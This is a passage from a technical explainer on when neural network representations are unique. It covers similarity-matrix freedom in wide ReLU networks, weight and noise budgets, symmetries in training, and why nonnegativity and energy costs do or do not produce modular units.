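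$$f_{\text{difference}} = 2\,\text{ReLU}(d) - \text{ReLU}(d+1) + \tfrac12,$$

$$f_{\text{sum}} = \text{ReLU}(s+1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s) - \tfrac12.$$

| Input | Hidden units, difference network | Hidden units, sum network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | −0.5 |
| (1, −1) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 1) | 1, 2 | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 1 | 2, 1 | −0.5 |

Both networks solve the task, but they compute different functions. At the input (0, 0), for example, which is not part of the task, one outputs −0.5 and the other 0.5. Their similarity matrices are also almost unrelated. The correlation between the matrices' off-diagonal entries, a common measure that Theiss and colleagues use, is −0.03.

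We can add a third unit to the difference network by copying the first unit of the sum network and giving the copy an outgoing weight of zero. This doesn't change the difference network's function, but it raises the correlation between the two networks' similarity matrices to 0.69. Tripling the new unit's incoming weights and bias raises the correlation to 0.99, so the difference network looks like the sum network when judged by its similarity matrix.

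Theiss and colleagues prove that this problem is general for networks with ReLU units. As a network gets wider, the range of correlations it can reach without changing its function keeps growing, up to limits that do not depend on the function. If the tested inputs are *affinely independent*, these limits are −1 and +1 for any reference matrix whose off-diagonal entries are not all equal, including one measured in a brain. Inputs are affinely independent when none is a weighted average of the others, with weights that sum to one but may be negative. This typically holds when the number of inputs is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, so it is easy to satisfy with images.

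The proof works by adjusting the similarity of one pair of inputs at a time. If the inputs are affinely independent, a ReLU unit can have any nonnegative pattern of activity across them, so it can respond equally to two chosen inputs and to no others. Such a unit increases the similarity of that pair alone. Enough of these units, with suitable scales and no effect on the output, can bring the matrix as close as desired to the reference pattern or to its opposite. For $P$ inputs, $P(P-1)/2 - 1$ units beyond those in the smallest equivalent network are enough, which is 4,949 extra units for 100 images.

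The four XOR inputs are not affinely independent, because a plane can contain at most three affinely independent points. The near-perfect match above relies on a separate result for reference matrices produced by a network with the same activation function and inputs. When the inputs are not affinely independent and the reference matrix does not come from such a network, some matches are impossible. Suppose the inputs are the numbers −1, 0 and 1, and the reference matrix treats the two outer inputs as similar to each other but not to the middle one. A ReLU unit that is active for both outer inputs must also be active for the middle one, at the average of the two activities. Theiss and colleagues show that no ReLU network can therefore have a positive correlation with this reference.

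The enlarged network still contains the original features. Theiss and colleagues prove that for tanh units, among others, every feature of the smallest equivalent network also appears in all the larger ones, up to a change of scale. For ReLU units, the place where a necessary unit switches on or off stays the same, though its response may reverse direction. Recordings of every unit in the enlarged difference network would therefore include the two units that compute its output, but an observer could not identify them by the strength of their activity.

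### What a budget on squared weights fixes

Most of this freedom disappears if large weights are costly. Take a ReLU unit with an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 1. The sum of its squared weights is 16 + 1 = 17. Rebalancing the weights to 2 and 2 leaves the function unchanged and reduces the cost to 4 + 4 = 8, which is the minimum. In general, if a unit multiplies its incoming weight $w$ by $c$ and divides its outgoing weight $a$ by $c$, the cost is

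$$c^2w^2 + \frac{a^2}{c^2} \geq 2|wa|,$$

and it reaches this lower bound only when the two weights are the same size. A unit with many connections is cheapest when its incoming weights and bias have the same sum of squares as its outgoing weights. The budget therefore picks one scale for each unit.

It also silences units that contribute nothing, because a unit with an outgoing weight of zero uses the least energy when its incoming weights and bias are zero too. It can leave duplicates, however. Two identical units with incoming and outgoing weights of $\sqrt2$ have an energy of 4 each, or 8 together, the same as the single unit they replace. They also make the same combined contribution to the similarity matrix as that unit.

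In a linear network, balancing applies to whole directions of activity. The map from input to output can be divided into independent channels, each of which reads one direction of the input, multiplies it by a strength and writes the result to one direction of the output. (This is the singular value decomposition, $USV^T$, with the strengths in $S$.) Braun and colleagues show that in every minimum-weight-norm solution, each layer supplies the square root of each strength, just as 4 divides into 2 and 2:

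$$W_1 = R\sqrt{S}\,V^T, \qquad W_2 = U\sqrt{S}\,R^T.$$

The similarity matrix, $X^TVSV^TX$, is unique because it no longer contains $R$. But $R$ can be any rotation or reflection, so the lowest-energy network's units are as arbitrary as before. The result assumes that the network has two layers of weights and reaches the lowest possible training error.

For ReLU networks, Theiss and colleagues obtain a similar result for a fixed function, but with more conditions. The function determines where its kinks, the places where ReLU units switch on or off, must appear and how sharp they must be. It does not always determine which way the units face, because $\text{ReLU}(z)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-z)$ differ only by the linear function $z$. The cheapest networks all have the same similarity matrix if they meet two conditions:

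1. Units at the function's own kinks, facing one way or both, can reproduce the whole function, including any linear part, and the layer has enough units to do so. The function $f(x) = x$ fails this condition, because it has no kinks.
2. Only one division of the kinks between the two directions gives the right linear part.

When both conditions hold, each kink contributes to the similarity matrix in proportion to its strength in the function, and extra width makes no difference. All six types of XOR network meet both.

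A tent-shaped function shows how the second condition can fail. It rises from 0 at $x = -1$ to 1 at $x = 0$ and falls back to 0 at $x = 1$, and there are two mirror-image ways to build it:

$$\text{ReLU}(x+1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(x-1),$$

$$\text{ReLU}(1-x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(-x) + \text{ReLU}(-x-1).$$

After rebalancing, the two networks use the same amount of the weight budget, so a budget on weights alone does not favor either one. At $x = 1$, however, two units are active in the first network and none in the second.

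Theiss and colleagues also consider a budget on squared activity and squared outgoing weights. It gives a unique similarity matrix under similar conditions, but it may have no minimum. Suppose a network contains the unit $\text{ReLU}(x-2)$ and the only inputs are −1, 0 and 1. The unit outputs zero for all three, so its incoming weight can grow without limit and add no activity, while its outgoing weight shrinks towards zero. The total keeps falling but never reaches its lower bound. An activity budget therefore cannot determine the scale of a unit that never fires during the task.

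A weight budget at its lower bound constrains individual units more in a ReLU network than in a linear one. Every active unit must sit at one of the function's kinks, so its tuning curve can have only a few possible shapes. Its response can still be hard to interpret. In the difference network, both units mix the two inputs however small the budget, because they remain functions of $x_2 - x_1$.

The budget also doesn't always decide which function a network uses to solve its task. If all six types of XOR network produce outputs of ±0.5, the two that use the least energy are $|d| - \tfrac12$, based on the difference, and $\tfrac12 - |s|$, based on the sum. Each needs just two units facing in opposite directions and uses 2.83, not counting the output bias, while the other four types use 5.28. A budget can therefore narrow the six types to two. Training also found these two types most often,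 together in 171 of the 296 successful runs, although there was no penalty on the weights.

### Why unreliable weights have the same effect

A network may have a reason to keep its weights small even if they cost no energy. Suppose a linear unit has an incoming weight of 4, an outgoing weight of 1 and an input of 1, and each weight is subject to an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$. With errors $\delta$ and $\epsilon$, the output changes by

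$$(4+\delta)(1+\epsilon) - 4 = \delta + 4\epsilon + \delta\epsilon,$$

and the average squared change is $17\sigma^2 + \sigma^4$. With weights of 2 and 2, it is only $8\sigma^2 + \sigma^4$. The same 17 and 8 appear as in the energy budget, because each weight multiplies the error in the other.

Noise in the input adds the same error however the product is divided between the two weights. It passes through both weights, whose product is 4 in either case, so noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds $16\sigma^2$ to the average squared error. Braun and colleagues prove the corresponding results for whole linear networks. Input noise adds an error proportional to $\|W_2W_1\|^2$, which selects the least-squares solutions but doesn't determine how the two layers divide the product, so the elephant representation is still possible. With suitably scaled noise in the two layers, parameter noise adds an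 error that depends on $\|W_1X\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2$, the quantity that minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise. This is because strong hidden activity makes the output more sensitive to errors in the readout weights, and large readout weights make it more sensitive to errors in the incoming weights.

Accuracy on new data does not determine the internal activity either. In the miniature network, a test with the input (0, 1) could determine the product $aw_2$, but it would leave $a$ free. Braun and colleagues prove that even solutions with the lowest possible error on a second dataset can have task-agnostic activity, meaning activity whose similarity matrix depends on an arbitrary choice of weights.

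They tested the same ideas on ReLU networks trained on MNIST from eight starting points. They rescaled units, added units with zero outgoing weights, duplicated units, or changed the incoming weights in directions that never occur in the training images. Only the last change made the networks more vulnerable to input noise. Parameter noise harmed the networks with rescaled, added or duplicated units more than the originals, but didn't affect those with changes in unused input directions. Networks with duplicated units were more robust to parameter noise than those with rescaled or added units because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

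Braun and colleagues suggest that the need to be robust to parameter noise could help explain why brains and artificial networks often develop similar representations. At least in linear networks, though, this could explain only why their similarity matrices match. Rotating the hidden layer changes neither $\|W_1X\|^2$ nor $\|W_2\|^2$, so every rotation is equally robust to this kind of noise.

### Squared costs, absolute costs and rotation

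As we saw with the spot network, rotation leaves a squared, or *L2*, cost unchanged. An absolute-value, or *L1*, cost adds up the sizes of the activities. Rotating the activity vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which keeps the L2 cost at 1 but raises the L1 cost from 1 to 1.41. Minimising the L1 cost therefore favours putting all the activity in one unit. Rotation also leaves the L2 cost of the weights unchanged, since $\|RW_1\|^2 = \|W_1\|^2$ for any rotation $R$, but it generally changes the sum of absolute weights. According to Whittington and Dorrell, L2 is the only energy cost that does not constrain rotation.

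However, breaking the symmetry does not guarantee readable units. For the three spots of light in the original size-and-brightness example, the absolute activities add up to 12 in the network with separate size and brightness units. After the 45-degree rotation they add up to 11.31, because spot C then activates just one unit. An L1 penalty on these spots would therefore favour the rotated network, whose units mix size and brightness. As before, excluding that network requires nonnegativity.

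Linear autoencoders show more precisely what an L2 penalty can and cannot select. An autoencoder compresses its input into a small hidden layer, and a decoder reconstructs the input from that layer. The best linear autoencoder with $k$ hidden units retains the $k$ directions in which the data vary most, the top *principal directions*. Without a penalty, however, it learns only the space these directions span, because the decoder can undo any invertible linear mixing of the hidden units.

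An earlier paper had reported that trained linear autoencoders recover the principal directions themselves, which the symmetry should make impossible. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, found from the code that training had included a standard L2 penalty, $\lambda(\|W_1\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2)$. They proved that this penalty reduces the freedom from all invertible matrices to rotations and reflections, and forces the encoder and decoder to be transposes of each other. The principal directions are then the left singular vectors of the decoder, so a singular value decomposition can extract them. The penalty also eliminates any direction whose squared singular value in the data is below $\lambda$.

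The hidden units can still rotate, so a single unit need not correspond to a principal direction. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) removes this rotational freedom by penalising some hidden units more than others. At the best solutions, each unit corresponds to one principal direction, and only its sign remains free.

Even so, a principal direction may not be a meaningful variable. If size and brightness varied by the same amount and tended to increase together, the principal directions would be their sum and their difference. Every network trained with the unequal penalty would then have the mixed units of the rotated spot network, with the same tuning curves up to sign, and none would have a size unit.

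### What training does without an explicit budget

Training can also affect which of the equivalent networks emerges, even without a penalty. Consider *gradient flow*, an idealised form of training in which the weights move continuously in the direction that reduces the error $L$ fastest. Rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change $L$. Differentiating with respect to the scale factor therefore gives

$$w\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} - a\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = 0,$$

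where $w$ now includes the unit's bias. Under gradient flow, $w$ changes at the rate $-\partial L/\partial w$ and $a$ at the rate $-\partial L/\partial a$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\|w\|^2 - \|a\|^2\right) = -2\left(w\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} - a\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\right) = 0.$$

Training never changes the difference between the squared sizes of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. A unit that starts with weights of 4 and 1 keeps a difference of 15, so it can never reach the balanced state. Zhao and colleagues discuss how parameter symmetries produce such conserved quantities. For the same reason, training a linear network conserves an entire matrix, $W_1W_1^T - W_2^TW_2$.

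If all the initial weights are small, every difference $\|w\|^2 - \|a\|^2$ starts near zero, and the layers stay nearly balanced without an energy budget. This helps to explain why Braun and colleagues obtained task-specific activity when they trained their ReLU networks from small weights. Practical training takes finite steps, so it conserves the differences only approximately. If a penalty of $\gamma(\|w\|^2 + \|a\|^2)$ is added, they are no longer conserved and decay as $e^{-4\gamma t}$.

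This kind of penalty, known as *weight decay*, can merge units as well as balance them. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) studies symmetries that act like mirrors, such as swapping two units. If the two units have incoming weights of 3 and 1, swapping them gives 1 and 3. The midpoint, 2 and 2, lies on the mirror, and its sum of squares is 8 instead of 10. Ziyin proves that moving to the mirror always reduces the sum of squared weights, and that with strong enough weight decay, every minimum lies on the mirror. For a swap, the two units then become identical. Other symmetries can make a weight zero or make a weight matrix lose some of its independent directions.

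A squared penalty on its own usually shrinks weights without making them exactly zero. In the balancing example, however, the smallest squared penalty for a unit with overall strength $p = wa$ is $2|p|$, so penalizing the squares of the two weights amounts to penalizing the absolute value of their product, which can remove weak contributions entirely. Ziyin shows that weight decay has a similar L1 form for every mirror symmetry.

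Noise can lead to the same states without weight decay. *Stochastic gradient descent*, the usual way to train networks, estimates each step from a small random batch of data. Near a mirror, each batch multiplies the weights' distance from it by a different factor. If the factor is equally likely to be 1.6 or 0.5, the distance almost certainly shrinks over many steps, because one step of each kind multiplies it by 0.8, even though the average factor is 1.05. Once the weights are exactly on the mirror, gradient steps cannot move them off it. In Ziyin's experiments, training with a high learning rate (large steps) and no weight decay produced sparse regression weights and low-rank matrices, and these structures disappeared when Ziyin removed the symmetry.

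These forces push networks towards the redundant settings that the uniqueness theorems for tanh networks exclude, as Farrugia-Roberts warned they might. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024) treats this collapse as a loss of capacity and proposes preventing it by removing the symmetries from the loss. In *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) also see a benefit, because merging unneeded units makes a network simpler. When they trained a network from very small weights to imitate another network, all its units were nearly identical at first. The error fell quickly when pairs of units became distinct and levelled off between these changes. They conjecture that, for a given strength of regularisation, a layer can contain only a limited number of distinct units,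 however wide it is, but they have proved this only in a special case.

Merging leaves fewer different tuning curves to interpret but does not determine which variables those curves depend on. In a linear network, the symmetric states have low rank, so the activity occupies fewer dimensions but can still be rotated within them.

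## Why does nonnegativity tie units to single variables?

The rotated spot network would need a constant boost, or *baseline*, to avoid negative activity, and this would use energy. In general, a unit that mixes independent variables needs a larger baseline than a unit that encodes just one. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) stated two theorems based on this observation in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*. In October 2026 they corrected the second, which holds only if the units' activities are linear functions of the variables, a condition that ReLU units need not meet.

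### Earlier methods that relied on nonnegativity

*Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (Lee and Seung, 1999) approximates a table of nonnegative data, such as the pixels of many face images, by the product of two nonnegative matrices. One matrix holds a set of patterns, and the other holds the amount of each pattern in each image. Because no entry in either matrix can be negative, patterns can add but never cancel, so the method tends to find patterns that resemble parts of a face.

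In 2002 Mark Plumbley proved a guarantee for a related problem, recovering independent, nonnegative sources when only linear mixtures of them are observed. *Blind nonnegative source separation using biological neural networks* (2017) describes his two-step solution. The first step makes the mixtures uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, without subtracting their means. The results differ from the sources only by an unknown rotation. The second step rotates them until no value is negative, which recovers the sources up to their order. The mixing weights may be negative, unlike in Lee and Seung's method.

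Plumbley's theorem requires the sources to be *well grounded*. *Biologically plausible single-layer networks for nonnegative independent component analysis* (2020) defines this as each source having some probability of falling below any positive number, however small. For example, if two sources vary uniformly between 0 and 1, their joint values fill a square with one corner at the origin and two sides along the axes. Rotating the square about the origin by any angle less than 90 degrees moves part of it across an axis, which makes some values negative. If the sources varied between 5 and 6 instead, the square would be far enough from the axes to rotate slightly without any values becoming negative.

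Plumbley's second step allows only rotation. Neurons and artificial units can also shift their activity upward, which moves a rotated square back into the nonnegative region. Whittington and colleagues allow this shift and count the energy it uses.

### The cost of a baseline

Suppose that $k$ independent variables $e_1, \dots, e_k$ each have mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ and range from $-a$ to $a$. Unit $j$ has activity

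$$z_j = \sum_i M_{ji}e_i + b_j,$$

where $M_{ji}$ is its weight on variable $i$ and $b_j$ is its baseline. The average square of any quantity equals its variance plus the square of its mean. The mean of $z_j$ is $b_j$, so the unit's average energy is

$$\mathbb{E}[z_j^2] = \sigma^2\sum_i M_{ji}^2 + b_j^2.$$

The lowest value of $M_{ji}e_i$ is $-a|M_{ji}|$. Because the variables are independent, all these terms can be at their lowest together, so the baseline must be at least $a\sum_i|M_{ji}|$. Anything more wastes energy. Substituting this baseline and adding up the units gives

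$$\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2 = (\sigma^2 + a^2)\sum_{j,i}M_{ji}^2 \;+\; a^2\sum_j\sum_{i\neq l}|M_{ji}||M_{jl}|.$$

Whittington and colleagues hold the total variance of the units, $C = \sigma^2\sum_{j,i} M_{ji}^2$, at a fixed positive value, because otherwise the code that uses the least energy would keep every unit at zero. The first term is then $(1 + a^2/\sigma^2)C$ for every code. The second term is zero if each unit has a nonzero weight on at most one variable, and positive otherwise. The linear codes that use the least energy are therefore modular, which is Theorem 1.

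For two variables that are uniform on [−1, 1], $a = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1/3$. Each code in the table uses two units and has a total variance of 2/3.

| Weights of the two units | Baseline of each unit | Energy from variance | Energy from baselines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 0.67 | 2 | 2.67 |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | 0.67 | 3.92 | 4.59 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 1.41 | 0.67 | 4 | 4.67 |

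Even in the aligned code, the baselines account for three quarters of the energy, and the energy rises steeply as soon as the units leave the axes. After a rotation by an angle $\theta$ of up to 90 degrees, the baselines use $2(1 + \sin 2\theta)$, so a turn of only 5 degrees raises the total from 2.67 to 3.01. Because even slight mixing raises the energy this much, the theorem predicts exactly modular units instead of approximately modular ones.

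The derivation assumes that the variables can reach their lowest values together. If they never do, a mixed unit can stay nonnegative with a smaller baseline, so mixing works better for some correlated variables.

Theorem 1 also has a gap, since it fixes the total variance but doesn't require the units to represent every variable. A layer in which one unit encodes size and all the others are silent also reaches the minimum, even though it doesn't encode brightness.

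### Adding a readout

Theorem 2 closes this gap by requiring the network to reproduce a set of measurements, $x = De$, through a linear readout of its units, $x = Wz + b_x$. The matrix $D$ mixes the variables, and its columns must be at right angles to each other and have the same length, $s$. Comparing the two expressions for $x$ gives $WM = D$, so no variable can be missing from the hidden layer.

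The readout also determines how much the activity must vary, because weak activity needs strong readout weights. Suppose the hidden layer encodes the variables along $k$ independent directions with strengths $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k$ (the singular values of $M$). The readout has to amplify direction $i$ by $s/\lambda_i$. If the squared readout weights add up to $K$, then

$$K \geq s^2\sum_i\frac{1}{\lambda_i^2} \geq \frac{s^2k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

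where the second step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Since $\sum_i\lambda_i^2$ is the sum of the squared weights in $M$, the energy must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2 \geq (\sigma^2+a^2)\frac{k^2s^2}{K} + a^2\sum_j\sum_{i\neq l}|M_{ji}||M_{jl}|.$$

A code reaches the lowest possible value if it gives each variable its own unit or units and encodes all variables equally strongly. Any mixed unit makes the last term positive. So among linear, nonnegative codes with a given $K$, every minimum-energy code is modular and represents every variable. In the two-variable example with $s = 1$ and $K = 2$, the minimum is again 2.67. Doubling $K$ to 4 allows weaker activity and halves the minimum to 1.33.

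Whittington and colleagues show that the condition on $D$ is approximately met when a large number of measurements each mix a few variables at random, because the columns of $D$ are then close to orthogonal and similar in length. Replacing the fixed $K$ with a penalty on squared readout weights gives the same result. For other mixing matrices, they argue, but don't prove, that modular codes should be optimal when the weight penalty is small. *Convex Efficient Coding* later gave exact conditions for such matrices, again for linear codes.

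### The October 2026 correction

Whittington and colleagues published the theorems at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023. Jacob Zavatone-Veth later found an error in the proof of Theorem 2. The October 2026 version adds the conditions that the code is linear and that the squared readout weights have a fixed sum. The 2023 version required that sum only to be finite.

Without a fixed sum, a network could halve all its activity and double its readout weights, which would leave the output the same and cut the activity energy to a quarter. It could repeat this forever, so there would be no lowest-energy code.

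The linearity condition matters more. When a layer has more units than there are variables, some changes in activity don't affect the output because they cancel in the readout. The original proof left out these changes, but a nonlinear code can use them to stay nonnegative without a baseline.

Whittington and colleagues give a counterexample with the same two uniform variables. First rotate them by 45 degrees:

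$$u = \frac{e_1+e_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{e_1-e_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Four units can then have activities $\text{ReLU}(u)$, $\text{ReLU}(v)$, $\text{ReLU}(-u)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-v)$. Each rotated variable has an *ON* unit, active when the variable is positive, and an *OFF* unit, active when it is negative. Because $\text{ReLU}(u) - \text{ReLU}(-u) = u$, the readout can subtract each OFF unit from its ON unit and then undo the rotation. The readout's squared weights add up to 4.

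All four units mix $e_1$ and $e_2$, but at most one unit in each pair is active at a time. The squared activities therefore sum to $u^2 + v^2 = e_1^2 + e_2^2$, which averages 2/3, half the 4/3 average for the best linear code with $K = 4$.

No nonnegative code can have an average energy below 2/3 with this readout budget. The proof compares the activity for an input $e$ with the activity for its opposite, $-e$. The readout's outputs for these inputs must differ by $2De$, which with $K = 4$ requires the squared distance between the two activity patterns to average at least 4/3. Two nonnegative patterns have a nonnegative dot product, so the squared distance between them is at most the sum of their energies. Since $e$ and $-e$ are equally likely, the average energy must be at least half of 4/3, which is 2/3.

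### A tie between aligned and mixed units

This calculation gives the same result for any rotation angle, not just 45 degrees, because rotation leaves $e_1^2 + e_2^2$ unchanged and the squared readout weights always add up to 4. With no rotation, the four units are ON and OFF units for $e_1$ and $e_2$ themselves, and this modular code also uses 2/3. Here are the two codes for three inputs, with the ON units listed first.

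| Input $(e_1, e_2)$ | Aligned units | Mixed units | Energy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1.41, 0, 0 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1.41, 0 | 2 |

For these variables, nonnegativity and squared penalties together do not favour modular units over mixed ones. They also don't determine the similarity matrix, because the dot product of the last two patterns is 1 in the aligned code and 0 in the mixed code.

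A layer of ReLU units can produce any of these codes with zero biases and the right incoming weights. If the layer receives $e_1$ and $e_2$ directly, the squared incoming weights also add up to 4 for every rotation, so a penalty on them does not favor any rotation. The earlier result that ReLU activity cannot be rotated freely still holds, because it concerns applying a matrix to the activity of an existing layer, whereas here the incoming weights rotate before the ReLU acts. The output stays the same because the function is linear. The kink of each ON unit cancels the kink of its OFF unit, so we cannot tell from the function where the units switch on.

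The energy argument therefore gives no reason to expect modular units when a wide ReLU layer represents independent variables that are symmetric around zero. If such units do appear, they must have another explanation, such as the course of training, a shortage of units or a different kind of penalty. Before the correction, Whittington and Dorrell said that the best code under nonnegativity and energy efficiency assigns each neuron to one variable. The theorem supports this for linear codes with baselines, but not for rectified codes in general.

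### When a nonlinear network must use a linear code

The counterexample needs four units for two variables. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) shows that without spare units, a flexible nonlinear network can be forced into a linear code. The network classifies inputs. It can transform its input in any continuous way, but it must compute the class scores from its hidden layer with a linear readout.

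In this setting, the correct scores are linear functions of $n$ underlying variables. To get every class probability right, the readout must reproduce $n$ independent combinations of those variables. If the hidden layer has exactly $n$ units, every change in its activity changes the readout's output, so the activity must be linear in the variables. With more than $n$ units, the activity can include nonlinear components that don't affect the output.

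Zhou and Klindt then add nonnegativity and an energy penalty. Their variables are also nonnegative and usually small, so the units don't need baselines. Mixing still raises the energy, but now because a mixed unit adds up the means of its variables. Suppose two independent variables of this kind both have mean 1 and variance 1. Two units that each copy one variable have an average energy of 2 each, or 4 in total. Units with weights (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) have the same variance but a mean of 1.4, so the total rises to 5.92. Negative weights could lower the means, but they would make a unit's activity negative whenever the negatively weighted variable was large and the other was near zero. Zhou and Klindt prove that, when the variance within classes is fixed, the least-energy code gives each variable exactly one unit.

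Networks with and without a ReLU on the hidden layer were trained ten times each. Every version recovered the variables almost perfectly up to a linear mixture, but only the ReLU networks trained on sparse, nonnegative variables came to represent one variable per unit. This alignment was slow, and weight decay made it much faster. In ReLU networks trained on variables that lay on a sphere, the units still represented mixtures of variables. Allowing the variables to take negative values made the alignment substantially worse.

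This result covers nonlinear networks, but it assumes that the number of units equals the number of variables. An investigator who records from a brain or a trained network usually doesn't know how many variables there are.

### When one variable needs two units

ON and OFF units are common in biology. *Efficient population coding of sensory stimuli* (2022) lists examples from the mammalian retina, the fruit fly's visual system and the touch-sensitive neurons in its legs. In the paper's model of noisy spiking neurons, the maximum information a population can carry is the same for any mix of ON and OFF neurons. Information alone therefore doesn't explain why the nervous system splits some variables and not others.

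*Convex Efficient Coding* derives an explanation from energy use. In its model, each unit's activity can be any nonnegative function of a single variable $I$, as long as a linear readout plus a constant can recover $I$. The best code minimizes the average squared activity plus $\lambda$ times the squared readout weights. Its units have at most two kinds of tuning curve, $\text{ReLU}(I-b)$ and $\text{ReLU}(b-I)$, each multiplied by some scale.

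To compare one channel with two, suppose a channel has mean square $m$ before scaling. At scale $\alpha$ its readout weight is $1/\alpha$, so its penalty is $\alpha^2m + \lambda/\alpha^2$, which is at least $2\sqrt{\lambda m}$. Dropping the common factor $2\sqrt\lambda$ leaves a minimum penalty of $\sqrt m$ per channel. If $I$ is uniform between 0 and 1, a single ON channel has a penalty of $\sqrt{1/3} \approx 0.577$. Splitting the range at 0.5 gives two channels with penalties of about 0.204 each, for a lower total of 0.408.

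An OFF unit becomes expensive if $I$ is usually zero, because the unit is then active most of the time. Let $P_0$ be the probability that $I$ takes its lowest value, zero. Start with one ON channel and raise $b$ slightly above zero. The cost of the ON channel falls by about $b\langle I\rangle/\sqrt{\langle I^2\rangle}$, where angle brackets denote averages. The new OFF unit has activity $b$ whenever $I = 0$, and costs $b\sqrt{P_0}$. The split isn't worth making if

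$$P_0 > \frac{\langle I\rangle^2}{\langle I^2\rangle}.$$

For example, let $I$ be zero with probability $p$ and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The mean is $(1-p)/2$ and the mean square is $(1-p)/3$, so the condition becomes $p > 3(1-p)/4$. One channel is enough once the variable is zero more than 3/7 (about 43%) of the time. In simulations, the OFF unit covered less and less of the range as zeros became more common, and it vanished at the predicted threshold. *Convex Efficient Coding* uses this result to explain why dense codes in the retina split variables while sparse codes in the cortex do not.

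ON and OFF units for one variable are still modular, since each depends only on that variable. But each unit's tuning curve may show only half of the code. If a unit is silent for every negative value of the variable, its partner may still encode those values.

Sparse variables may also break the tie between aligned and mixed ReLU units, in favor of the aligned ones. Suppose two nonnegative variables are zero often enough to need one ON unit each. The aligned code then uses two units, and its squared readout weights add up to 2. After a 45-degree rotation, the sum of the variables is never negative and needs one unit, but their difference takes both signs and needs two. This mixed code has the same activity energy, but its squared readout weights add up to 3. Comparing these two codes doesn't show which code is best overall, but the result fits Zhou and Klindt's finding that alignment is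 worse when variables can be negative.

### What simulated networks learned

Whittington and colleagues tested their theory by training artificial networks with penalties on negative activity, squared activity and squared weights. To measure modularity, they estimated how much information each active unit carries about each variable. For each unit, they divided the information about its best variable by the sum over all variables. They then averaged this ratio over units and rescaled it so that 0 means no preference and 1 means that each unit carries information about only one variable. Several units can share a variable without lowering the score.

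Their simplest task had six independent variables, uniform between 0 and 1. A network with one hidden layer of 188 units received a random rotation of the variables and had to output six random linear combinations of them. In another version, a linear autoencoder with ten hidden units compressed 50 linear mixtures of six variables. Networks trained with the full set of penalties developed modular units in both cases. The corrected theorem covers these conditions. The hidden units are linear, so they can't split a variable into ON and OFF halves to avoid the penalty for a baseline.

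The theory explains why each penalty is needed. Without the penalty on negative activity, the rest of the loss is the same for every rotation. Without the penalty on activity, a large baseline adds nothing to the loss. Without the penalty on weights, the network can keep shrinking its activity and enlarging its readout weights, which removes the lower limit on how much the activity varies.

ReLUs make activity sparse as well as nonnegative, but sparsity alone doesn't seem to produce modular units. When the shallow linear network was trained with sparsity penalties of various strengths on its activity, its units stayed mixed. Sparsity penalties on the weights didn't help either.

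For the two uniform variables, with signed activity and no baselines, the average absolute activity of two aligned units adds up to 1, while that of two units rotated by 45 degrees adds up to 0.94. A sparsity penalty alone therefore favours the mixed code, as it did for the three spots of light. If activity must also be nonnegative, linear units need baselines. The total is then 2 for the aligned code and 2.83 for the mixed code, so the same penalty favours the aligned code.

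Sparsity does work for categories, only one of which is present at a time. Whittington and colleagues trained an autoencoder on six fixed patterns, one per category. Of the versions they tried, only those with their full set of constraints or with a sparsity penalty learned separate units for the categories. They also prove, under conditions like those of Theorem 2, that the optimal code gives different categories orthogonal activity patterns. If activity is nonnegative, orthogonal patterns cannot share an active unit, so each unit responds to at most one category. The counterexample doesn't apply to this theorem, because any function of a category label can be written as a linear function of a list with a 1 for the current category and 0s for the rest.

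For networks that must undo a nonlinear mixture, the evidence is empirical, as the correction states. Whittington and colleagues cubed the inputs of the six-variable task and trained a network with five hidden layers. The early layers contained mixed units, and the units became more modular towards the output. Deep autoencoders trained on variables mixed by a random ReLU network showed the same trend towards their compressed layer.

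They also trained *variational autoencoders*, which add noise to the compressed layer and penalise it for carrying too much information. They trained these on Shapes3D, a standard set of images of simple objects in a coloured room, in which six properties such as object shape and wall colour vary independently. They added the penalties on negative activity and on decoder weights, but no separate activity penalty, because the standard training objective already includes one. The scores were competitive with those of β-VAEs, a type of autoencoder designed to separate variables.

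On dSprites, a simpler set of images with five varying properties, stronger weight penalties gave more modular codes, which generally scored higher than those of any β-VAE. The β-VAEs with the most modular codes had stopped using some of their hidden units and reconstructed the images poorly. The constrained networks had modular codes and also reconstructed the images well.

These results are encouraging, but they cannot extend to all nonlinear data, because provably no method can recover independent variables from an arbitrary nonlinear mixture without further assumptions about the data or the model. The success on Shapes3D and dSprites must therefore depend partly on how those images vary or on the networks' architecture, but we cannot tell from the theorems which features matter.

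## When do constrained units mix variables, and when are their responses unique?

A unit that mixes independent variables needs a large baseline, because all the variables can reach their lowest values at once. But most variables that an animal or a network deals with are not independent. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out when the best linear code for any given set of inputs is modular. They found that correlation matters much less than the *range* of the variables, meaning which combinations of their values ever occur.

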